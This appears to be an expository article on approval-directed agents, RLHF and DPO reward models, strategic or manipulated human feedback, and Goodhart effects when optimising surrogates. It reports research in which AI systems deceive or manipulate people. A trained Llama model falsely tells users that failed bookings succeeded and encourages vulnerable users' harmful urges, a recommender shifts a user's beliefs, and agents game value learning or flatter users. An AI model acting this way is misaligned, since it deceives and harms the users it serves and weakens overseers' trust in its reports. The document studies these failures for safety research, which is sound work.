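Several critics doubt that the proposal avoids goal-directed behaviour. *Possibility of act-based agents*, a set of notes collected by IssaRice, includes the objection that taking the most approved action still means maximising a score. A search through descriptions of long plans might find one that brainwashes a simulated overseer into approving it. One reply is that this happens only if the agent searches over whole plans, whereas Christiano's agent can seek approval for one action at a time. That makes the search smaller, but a single action can still have a misleadingly attractive description.

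Christiano also suggested that the agent could choose the steps of its own reasoning by predicting which ones the overseer would approve of. It would then have no reason to look for errors in her ratings, because she wouldn't approve of its doing so. A critic objected that this only moves the errors down a level. The agent also can't choose every step this way, since predicting approval is itself a computation. Christiano accepted that at some point a program simply follows its instructions, but noted that the same is true of an agent that pursues goals.

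A more formal result also favours the critics. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) analyse a common design for learning agents, in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic only reduces its prediction error and the actor only increases the predicted reward, but together they behave like a single agent that maximises the actual reward. An approval-directed agent that consists of a rating predictor and a chooser has much the same structure, so it may behave as if its goal were the overseer's actual rating. Such an agent can gain by influencing the overseer if she rates an action after it has had time to affect her, but not if the standard is what she would have said beforehand.

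In the discussion of *Recent AI safety work*, a reader asked how such an agent would differ from an upload, a working copy of the overseer's mind. The reply was that the agent only has to predict the overseer's ratings, which may take far less computation than simulating her. Christiano was more worried about the instruction to consider each action "at length". Someone who reflects for a very long time might come to care about different things, so he thought it safer to predict what she would say after a few hours at her desk.

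### The idea in 2026

Byrnes (2026) defends approval-directed agents in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*. IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's scheme for building such agents. Byrnes doesn't think IDA would work very well but wants to keep the underlying idea.

He starts from an analogy by Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. An agent that maximises the output of its utility function might rewrite the function to return a higher number. The remedy is to evaluate every plan with the current function, which gives rewriting it a low score. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's evaluation might deceive her to get a better one. The remedy is to evaluate plans by her current judgement, since she would now object to the deception.

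Demski saw two difficulties. First, the overseer can't inspect millions of plans herself, so the agent needs a learned substitute for her judgement, and the substitute can be wrong. The agent is then relying on a surrogate again, although this one scores plans by her approval. Second, the substitute is limited by her knowledge. If the agent is inventing a new technology and has an idea that depends on concepts she has never heard of, her present judgement is of little use.

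Byrnes cites human pride as evidence that the remedy can work. Someone who admires an honest friend may come to take pride in his own honesty. He could trick the friend into thinking him honest and enjoy the approval later, but when he considers the trick, he imagines the friend being appalled by it, and this counts against doing it. Byrnes doesn't claim that the example solves either of Demski's problems, and he offers no plan for building such an AI.

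One commenter objected that no feedback corrects imagined approval when it departs from what is actually good. The commenter also thought that people in fields where work is hard to judge, such as philosophy, mainly seek the approval of living colleagues. Byrnes answered that he was studying what brains can do, so it was enough that some people sometimes act on pride even when those they care about will despise them for it. This is a fair defence of the example, but it doesn't explain how an AI would notice that its imagined overseer no longer resembled the real one.

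Another reader of Byrnes's post asked whose approval an AI would learn to value, since copies of a model might come to care about one another's approval instead of people's. This reader also suggested addressing Demski's second problem by rewarding the AI for explaining its ideas in terms that the simulated human can understand. New concepts have origins, and an overseer who can't follow any explanation of how a concept arose has a reason to reject the plan.

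### Reward models

Engineers face the same choice between modelling preferences and learning behaviour when they train AI systems on human judgements. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) is an influential early example of the modelling approach. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and said which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give the clips scores that predicted these answers through the Bradley–Terry model. The agent then learned to increase its score, and people compared clips of its new behaviour.

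This took about 700 comparisons for tasks with simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari video games. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Almost anyone can recognise a good backflip, even though few people could write down a formula for one, let alone control the robot's joints to perform it.

For language models, the corresponding method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model r learns from their choices. The language model is a policy π, which gives every response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). In the second stage of training, it learns to maximise

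E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the language model before this training, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

### Direct preference optimisation

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula,

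π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to train the policy on the comparisons directly, a method they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It minimises the average of

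−ln σ( β ln( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β ln( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ),

where people preferred y_w to y_l, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose people prefer itinerary A to itinerary B 75% of the time, and the reference model writes B twice as often as A. A's reward is then higher than B's by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by three, from 1:2 to 3:2. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by nine, to 9:2. DPO can learn these odds from the comparisons without computing a reward first.

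*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes DPO as much simpler to implement, since it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. But the trained policy still contains an implicit reward function. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the term β ln(π/π_ref) acts as a reward model, and anyone with the probabilities from both π and π_ref can use it to score a response. DPO therefore produces a policy and a surrogate in the same network.

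If the reference model had written B ten times as often as A, the best odds at β = 1 would be 3:10, and the trained model would still usually write the itinerary that people like less. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only when this doesn't happen, which requires

ln( π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

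for every pair. This seems to blame the wrong part of the method. The substitution behind DPO works for any reference model that gives both responses a positive probability, and if the comparisons reflect the 75% rate, both methods arrive at 3:10. B stays ahead because of the penalty, which they share. Yang and colleagues are right, however, that DPO's loss can fall while the model continues to favour the worse response. They propose adding a constraint that puts the preferred response ahead.

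### Why an explicit reward model often wins

In theory, a separate reward model should bring no benefit. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that learning a reward model first and learning directly from comparisons lead to the same policy if the reward models and policies can represent the same reward functions, the optimisation is exact, and the best policy is among those available. A reward model also can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and it may lose some.

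Swamy and colleagues then compared the routes on summarising text, using the same starting language model, human comparisons and DPO training method for both. In the direct route, the policy learned from the human comparisons. In the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, an explicit reward model ranked them, and the policy learned from the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with the explicit reward model, and the gap stayed about the same as the amount of data changed. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons through DPO.

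They examined several explanations for the gap:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it as the whole answer |
|---|---|
| The policy's own summaries are more informative | The reward model that ranks them adds no new human judgements |
| The explicit route stays closer to the reference model | Both routes used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| Extra examples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the examples barely helped |
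| Reward models can learn from more varied data | The explicit route still helped when all the data came from one model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | They were already more accurate on familiar ones, which also needs explaining |

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples. In a maze, a reward model only needs to learn that reaching the exit without passing through walls is better than anything else, but a policy has to learn the right direction in every cell. The implicit reward in DPO is a sum with one term per token (a word or part of a word), so it has to capture how promising each next token is, which is nearly as hard as learning to write. With a simple explicit reward model, the second stage only has to search among policies that are best for some simple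 reward.

If this is right, the gap should disappear when judging a summary is no easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues tried summaries of only two words, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A judge using ROUGE-L has to know that reference summary, and so could copy it out. The explicit reward model brought no improvement in this case.

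Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) support part of this account theoretically in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They show that RLHF can need far fewer comparisons than DPO when the true reward is sparse, for example when only three of a plan's 20 features matter. But they also show that either method can do better when the available reward models or policies don't include the correct one (misspecification).

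In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that an implicit reward model is worse because it must also learn to produce good responses. They prove that it can score every correct response at least m above every incorrect one while becoming at most exp(m/β) times as likely as the reference model to produce a correct response. With m = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a valid route once in 10¹⁵ attempts, the trained model may still need about 45 billion attempts to find one. They also ran an experiment with round trips through networks, like the traveller's 20 cities. Implicit reward models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit ones, but couldn't produce a single valid route.

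Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit reward models being more sensitive to wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit one adds up the probabilities of particular tokens, so training it to favour one response can lower the score of a paraphrase. They trained both kinds to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Both were perfectly accurate on the original wording, and the explicit models were also perfectly accurate on paraphrases, but the implicit ones were right on only about 2% of them.

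The two accounts are partly compatible, because Razin and colleagues measured how well reward models judge, while Swamy and colleagues mostly measured the policies that result. The ROUGE-L test fits both accounts, since ROUGE-L rewards exact words and sensitivity to wording is hardly a handicap there. The round-trip experiment, however, counts against the claim that an implicit reward model has to learn something as hard as production, at least for that task.

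Razin and colleagues also tested reward models trained on general conversations. The explicit ones usually did better when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and programming. An explicit surrogate may therefore generalise well to new descriptions of a familiar trip but have no advantage on a new kind of trip.

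## Answers that are mistaken, strategic or influenced by the agent

The judgements a reward model learns from limit how good it can be. Noisy-choice models assume that errors in those judgements are random and cancel out over many answers. But a principal can misunderstand what she is judging, or adjust her answers because she knows how the agent will use them. An agent that benefits from certain answers may also find ways to influence her to give them.

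### Judging what seems to have happened

In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched it on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. They were right to value a grasp but mistaken in thinking one had taken place. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that the agent should interpret such feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw.

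In their model, an evaluator cares about certain features of behaviour. Let λᵢ be the true strength of feature i, εᵢ the strength she believes it has, and rᵢ the value she places on it. Then

true utility = Σ λᵢrᵢ, but her score = Σ εᵢrᵢ.

One of their examples concerns a programmer who evaluates blocks of code. Suppose that a security vulnerability is worth −10 to her, a syntax error −2, simplicity 1 and validity 3. (These values are invented, but the features and her beliefs come from the paper.)

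| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −7 |

The table lists what she believes about each block. Block D really does contain a vulnerability, but she missed it.

From blocks A, B and C, the agent can work out the values of syntax errors, simplicity and validity. If it then assumes her score for D is correct, it concludes that a vulnerability and validity are together worth 3, so vulnerabilities do no harm. If it knows she missed the vulnerability in D, it can instead infer the value of vulnerabilities from block E, where she noticed one, and get the correct value of −10. It can then correct the score for D from 3 to −7, although she never noticed the vulnerability there.

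Lang and Forré prove that the agent can recover the utility of every possible behaviour if each true list of features is a weighted sum of lists that the evaluator believed at some point. Knowledge about her values can make up for a missing observation. But if she never notices any vulnerability and the agent knows nothing else about how she values them, it cannot learn their value from any number of code blocks.

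The method depends on knowing her beliefs. A score of 3 for block D could mean that she missed the vulnerability or that she doesn't mind it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this same ambiguity between preferences and biases. Lang and Forré show that the agent's model of her beliefs can be inexact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the correct model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained network, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

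### Answers with a motive

A principal who understands the agent's method may answer strategically. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies this problem in economic experiments, where subjects are paid based on their choices. A method is incentive compatible if the subject can't gain by lying.

Suppose the traveller has a ticket that is worth $30 to her. To find out its value, the agent offers to buy it at multiples of $10 up to $70, halving the range after each answer. It then carries out one of her choices at random, as experimenters commonly do. If she is honest, she sells at $40, refuses $20 and sells at $30, so on average she ends up with (40 + 30 + 30)/3, or about $33. If she pretends the ticket is worth $50, she refuses $40, then sells at $60 and $50, for an average of (30 + 60 + 50)/3, or about $47.

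Carrying out only the last choice doesn't solve the problem alone, because she would get $30 by answering honestly and $70 by pretending that the ticket is worth $70. Echenique and Prasad therefore make the payment depend only on her final answer but reduce the chance of a sale steeply as the price rises. Suppose each $10 increase in price cuts the chance of a sale to a third, and she keeps the ticket if there is no sale. If a sale at $30 has probability p, overstating the value by $10 gains her 10 × p/3 = 3.3p on average, and overstating it by $20 gains only 20 × p/9 = 2.2p. She always does best by overstating the value by exactly $10, so the agent can subtract $10 to find the true value. The agent can still halve the range of possible values with each question, so it needs few questions.

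Acting on the last answer can also make complete honesty optimal if the agent instead compares the principal's current favourite with one new option at a time and finally gives her the winner. Rejecting an option she prefers can then only leave her with something worse. But the agent needs an option for every set of preferences it wants to distinguish, and the number of these can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Echenique and Prasad found a much faster method for one special case, learning the probabilities that someone assigns to n events. It takes about n^(3/2) questions, ignoring logarithms, and with high probability lying gains no more than a small amount set in advance.

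### Paying for honesty

When an agent divides goods among several principals, it can use payments to make honesty worthwhile. Blum and colleagues recommend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, under which each bidder pays for the loss that her presence causes the others:

payment = (others' best total value without her) − (others' total value in the chosen division).

Suppose Ann and Ben are bidding for a flight and a hotel room.

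| Bidder | Flight | Room | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $50 | $20 | $60 |
| Ben | $40 | $30 | $75 |

The best division gives Ann the flight and Ben the room, for a total of $80. Without Ann, Ben would have had both items, worth $75 to him, but now he has only the room, worth $30. Ann therefore pays $45 and is $5 better off. Ben pays $60 − $50 = $10 and is $20 better off.

If Ann claims that the flight is worth only $46 to her, she still gets it and still pays $45, because her own figure doesn't appear in the formula. If she claims less than $45, Ben gets both items and she loses her gain of $5. If she claims that both items together are worth $100 to her, she gets them for $75, which is $15 more than they are worth to her.

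The rule works because a bidder's value minus her payment equals the total value of the division minus a number she can't change. She therefore wants the agent to maximise the true total, which it can do only if it knows her true values. When the agent asks questions one at a time, her answers can affect what it asks the others, so honesty is guaranteed to be her best strategy only if they are honest too. The agent has to solve one extra elicitation problem for each bidder to find out what would happen without her. Blum and colleagues also warn that the usual guarantee fails if the division is only approximately optimal, as it may be when the agent relies on a surrogate.

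The rule assumes that bidders know their own values, don't care who gets the remaining items, and want to maximise their value minus what they pay. If there is only one principal, there is nobody else to compensate, so she pays nothing and the rule gives her whatever she says she likes best. She has no reason to lie if the agent serves only her and uses the answer only for this choice.

An agent that builds a surrogate uses each answer for many later choices, so acting on the last answer no longer protects it. If the traveller knows that her agent weighs her comfort against her employer's budget, she has a reason to give every early flight 0 points, and without payments, exaggerating has no immediate downside for her. The agent may later rule out a 7 a.m. flight even when it is the only one that would get her to a wedding. The assumption that she knows her own values can also be wrong, since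 people may construct their preferences while they answer.

### An agent with a stake in the answer

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an agent that learns its values from people while already acting on provisional ones. Such an agent may have a reason to avoid a question, ask it when the respondent is tired, or word it to produce a particular answer. For example, people often judge pulling a lever to divert a train onto one person differently from pushing someone in front of it, so the agent could ask about whichever version suits its current values.

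His example is deliberately absurd. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask which is right, it causes three deaths, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. These outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5 by its present, evenly divided values, averaging 1, so it prefers not to ask. The mistake is to judge its later actions by its present values. If it uses the values it will hold after the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

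The problem returns if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that people would say "cake". Asking is then worth 1, but not asking is worth 1.5 because it leaves the agent's values evenly divided. Armstrong proposes a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must therefore already value only cakes. The condition must also hold given any other fact. Otherwise the agent might, for example, avoid hearing that the right option is the harder one. Armstrong didn't know how to build a general agent that satisfies the condition.

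He therefore offers a simpler remedy, which compensates the agent for a change of values. When people replace its utility function u with v, it starts to maximise

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change).

If the agent expected to achieve 10 by its old utility function and expects only 4 by the new one, it gets a constant bonus of 6. It then expects 10 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking the change or causing it. But this indifference means the agent may have no reason to preserve the means people use to correct it. It would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. And the bonus doesn't ensure that the new values are good.

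### Changing the principal

Armstrong's agent manipulates which values it will learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an agent that can change the principal's own preferences. The reward function depends on the principal's state of mind, which the agent's actions can alter.

In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob would score the first one at −100, but as a believer he would score each later one at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, the total is zero after two theories and positive after three. If it instead used his original preferences throughout, it would leave him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would draw him back whenever he lost interest. Asking him again later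 might not help, because as a believer he would ask for more.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| How the agent judges its actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| By the principal's preferences at each moment | Can reward changing them |
| By her preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| By her preferences at the start | Can hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
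| By the preferences she would have had without the agent | Can't help her improve on them, and can still reward influence |
| By her preferences at each moment, with influence forbidden | May allow little except inaction |
| By her immediate reaction only | Can still reward influence, such as clickbait |
| By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| By every set she could come to have, none of which may do worse than under inaction | May allow only inaction |

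They conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their analysis assumes that the agent already knows every possible reward function and how its actions would change them, so better questions alone can't solve the problem. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, since a tutor or a therapist, for example, is supposed to change people.

### Systems trained on user feedback

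In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one task, users asked the model to book something, but the booking tool failed and the users didn't see the error. They tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

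In another task, users described problems such as gambling or violent urges, and some gave good ratings when the model encouraged the behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage them and gave the others appropriate advice. It could usually recognise the vulnerable users from background information, and in one variant it learned to identify them by their favourite colour. When both groups started with identical descriptions, the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

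To prevent this, Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false booking confirmations, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Adding safety data, even up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful advice, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

The model in these experiments could often identify which users to target. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a model can't identify them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is at fault in a dispute.

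Before training, the model told 34% of the people whom readers had judged to be at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure at 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the effect. The average rise was 11 points for people who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points for those who made no request. The model could still distinguish the two sides of a dispute as well as before, but it was more likely to take anyone's side.

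When users stated their goals during training, the model learned to serve those goals instead. It sided with at least 96% of users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, but it sided less often than before with users at fault who had other goals. Zhang and colleagues also tested publicly released models trained for empathy. Compared with the models they were based on, five of the six usable ones sided more often with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty.

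Both experiments used simulated users and fairly small models, so the rates may differ with real people. Neither measured lasting changes in what users want. But both show that a model can learn to get better ratings without giving better help. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with human evaluators, in which models trained on the evaluators' feedback learned to mislead them about factual and coding questions.

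### What more answers can't correct

Suppose the traveller's scores for a hotel have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and flattering photographs add 8 points to every score. The average of four scores has a standard error of 5, and the average of 100 has a standard error of 1, but both averages are 8 points too high in expectation. If the surrogate models every error as random, its uncertainty shrinks around the wrong score as more scores come in, and the agent has less and less reason to ask another question.

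Reward models have the same problem. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the effect of evaluators who systematically prefer replies that agree with them. More comparisons give a more accurate estimate of what the evaluators choose, including this bias. If the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing with a false claim than for correcting it, even weak optimisation for that reward makes the language model agree with such claims more often.

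The programmer's mistakes would have a similar effect. If she missed nine vulnerabilities for every one she noticed, an agent that ignored her beliefs would average her scores and put the value of a vulnerability at −1 instead of −10. If she scored ten times as many blocks and missed the same proportion, the estimate would still be −1 but would look more precise. Strategic errors also persist with more data, but the agent can correct them if it knows how the principal gains from lying, as it did when it subtracted $10 from the price of the ticket.

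Errors caused by influence are harder to detect because the surrogate may predict the principal's new answers perfectly. A test on fresh answers from Bob would show that he enjoys conspiracy theories. To find out that the system had changed him, someone would have to compare those answers with the ones he gave before he started using it.

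## How optimising a surrogate separates it from the true utility

A surrogate can mislead an agent even if its errors average zero. The agent picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan is more likely to score highest if the surrogate overrates it. This is one form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law also applies when the surrogate leaves out something the principal values, or when the search reaches plans unlike any that the agent has asked about.

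### The best of a thousand options

Suppose the true utilities V of 1,000 options are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and so are the surrogate's errors X. An option's score is S = V + X, which has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest score averages 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6.

V and X have the same distribution and contribute equally to the sum. For any given score s, each therefore has an expected value of s/2. The winning option has an expected true utility of 2.3, and the other 2.3 points of its score are error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal variables. With means of zero it is

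E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

| Number of options | Highest score | True utility of that option | Best true utility available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between the chosen option's score and its true utility grows with the number of options, but its true utility also keeps rising. A wider search never hurts the principal here, because the surrogate is equally unreliable about every option.

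Optimising a surrogate can hurt when it is less reliable about some options than others. Suppose the traveller's usual hotel is worth 8 to her and the surrogate scores it exactly. Unfamiliar hotels are all worth 2, but their scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 3, so each has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 8. The chance that at least one scores above 8 is 21% if the agent considers ten unfamiliar hotels and 90% if it considers 100. The expected true utility of the agent's choice is 6.8 with ten unfamiliar hotels, 2.6 with 100 and 2.0 with 1,000.

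### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each alternative and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen alternative will on average turn out worse than estimated. With three alternatives of equal value and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average shortfall is 0.85. With 30 alternatives it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

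The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, because errors then change the choice less often. It shrinks more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) revises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart. The analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time at that separation and 98% of the time at three standard deviations, where the average disappointment is 0.07.

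Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. Let D be everything the agent knows, and let mᵢ = E[Vᵢ | D] be its Bayesian estimate for option i. Because the agent bases its choice on D, learning which option it chose adds no information, so the expected true utility of the chosen option is exactly its m. This holds for any distribution and any number of options. For the 1,000 options, m is half the score, so the agent expects a utility of 2.3 and gets that on average.

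Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, but the correction can change which option the agent chooses when some scores have larger errors than others. Suppose the agent knows that the true utilities of unfamiliar hotels vary around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The error variance of their scores is 9, so on average only a tenth of the difference between a hotel's score and 2 reflects its true utility. A hotel that scores 12 has a Bayesian estimate of 3, and an unfamiliar hotel would need to score above 62 for the agent to choose it over the usual one.

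Readers of the post asked where such a prior should come from. One objected that the corrected estimates still depend on assumptions about values and errors, so the correction might only hide old mistakes. Using a hierarchical model to estimate the prior from the whole set of options partly addresses this objection. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did an article published a year later. But the spread of the scores gives only the sum of the variance in values and the variance in errors. To separate the two, the agent has to ask the principal about some of the options.

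### When the model is misspecified

Suppose the error variance in the first example is 4, but the agent still assumes it is 1 and halves every score. The best of 1,000 options now scores 7.2 on average. The agent expects a true utility of 3.6 and gets 1.4. The disappointment returns because the agent's Bayesian estimates come from the wrong model.

More data of the same kind may not help. Estimates from a misspecified model generally converge to pseudo-true values, which give the model's best achievable fit. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, note that these often differ from the quantities that matter for a decision. They studied when a Bayesian decision-maker's beliefs would nevertheless converge to pseudo-true values, and found that small changes in the prior could prevent this.

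For example, an additive surrogate can't represent the clash between the traveller's hire car and airport transfer. If the agent fits such a surrogate to unlimited answers, spread evenly over the four plans, least squares gives a base of 41.5, plus 2 points for the transfer and 4 for the car.

| Plan | True utility | Additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 41.5 |
| Transfer | 45 | 43.5 |
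| Car | 47 | 45.5 |
| Both | 46 | 47.5 |

No prediction is off by more than 1.5 points, and the errors average zero. The plan that the surrogate scores highest is still the wrong choice, and its score is too high.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning removes predictable disappointment. The usual argument for that claim assumes that the prior is objectively correct, or at least that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski considered this unrealistic, because the world is far more complicated than any model an agent inside it can hold. Calibrated learning, which corrects systematic errors as they appear, would help less with extreme scores than with ordinary ones, because the agent has rarely seen how options with extreme scores turn out.

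He also doubted that it is safe to maximise an average over many candidate utility functions. Suppose an agent considers three functions equally likely. One plan is worth 10 under the first two and −15 under the third, for an average of 1.67. A cautious plan is worth 1 under all three. The agent takes the first plan, which is terrible if the third function is the true one. Demski concluded that the true function may get no consideration unless it has more than half the weight.

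Armstrong replied that this holds only if utility is roughly linear in resources. If the agent knows that people's utility falls steeply when they lose something essential, it might put the third value at −100 and choose the cautious plan. Armstrong agreed that the true function must be among the hypotheses, but he hoped to ensure this by defining human preferences through a construction process and considering an enormous set of possible results. Demski accepted that such extra assumptions could reduce the problem, though he wasn't sure that assumptions about resources were the right ones.

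### Heavy-tailed errors

How much selection can raise true utility depends on how common very large errors are. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

Suppose an option's true utility is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the agent picks at random among the options that score above some threshold. The errors in the scores could be standard normal or heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of an overestimate above x is 1/(2x²) for x of at least 1, and underestimates of the same size are equally likely.

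| Threshold | Expected true utility, normal errors | Expected true utility, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

To score above 100, a good option needs an error above 99 and a bad one needs an error above 101. With the heavy tail, the chances are 1 in 19,602 and 1 in 20,402, so a score above 100 is almost useless for telling good options from bad ones. With normal errors, both chances are tiny, but the good option's is vastly larger, so nearly every option above the threshold is good.

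Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true utility of the selected options back to the average of all options. If the error is independent, its tail is light enough and true utility has no upper bound, expected true utility instead rises without limit. They also prove that with heavy tails, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from its starting point, by producing a response with an enormous score on rare occasions.

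Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. For random tokens, it was unclear in one case whether the scores were light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.03, at a large KL divergence of 13 nats (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural). They could not search every sequence, and later reward models may have heavier tails.

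Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that harder selection keeps raising true utility if the error depends on true utility. Kwa and colleagues consider a surrogate that is exact for very good and very bad options but has normally distributed errors for ordinary ones, whose true utility is within one standard deviation of the average. If those errors vary more than true utility does, almost all extremely high scores belong to ordinary options whose scores are too high. Selecting harder then can't raise true utility beyond the ordinary range, even though the surrogate is unbiased at every level of true utility.

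### Features left out

A surrogate with no random error can still omit part of the true utility. Suppose the traveller has ten free hours a day, which the agent divides between s hours of sightseeing and r hours of rest. Her utility is ln s + ln r, but the surrogate includes only sightseeing.

| Sightseeing (hours) | Rest (hours) | Surrogate, ln s | True utility, ln s + ln r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
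| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

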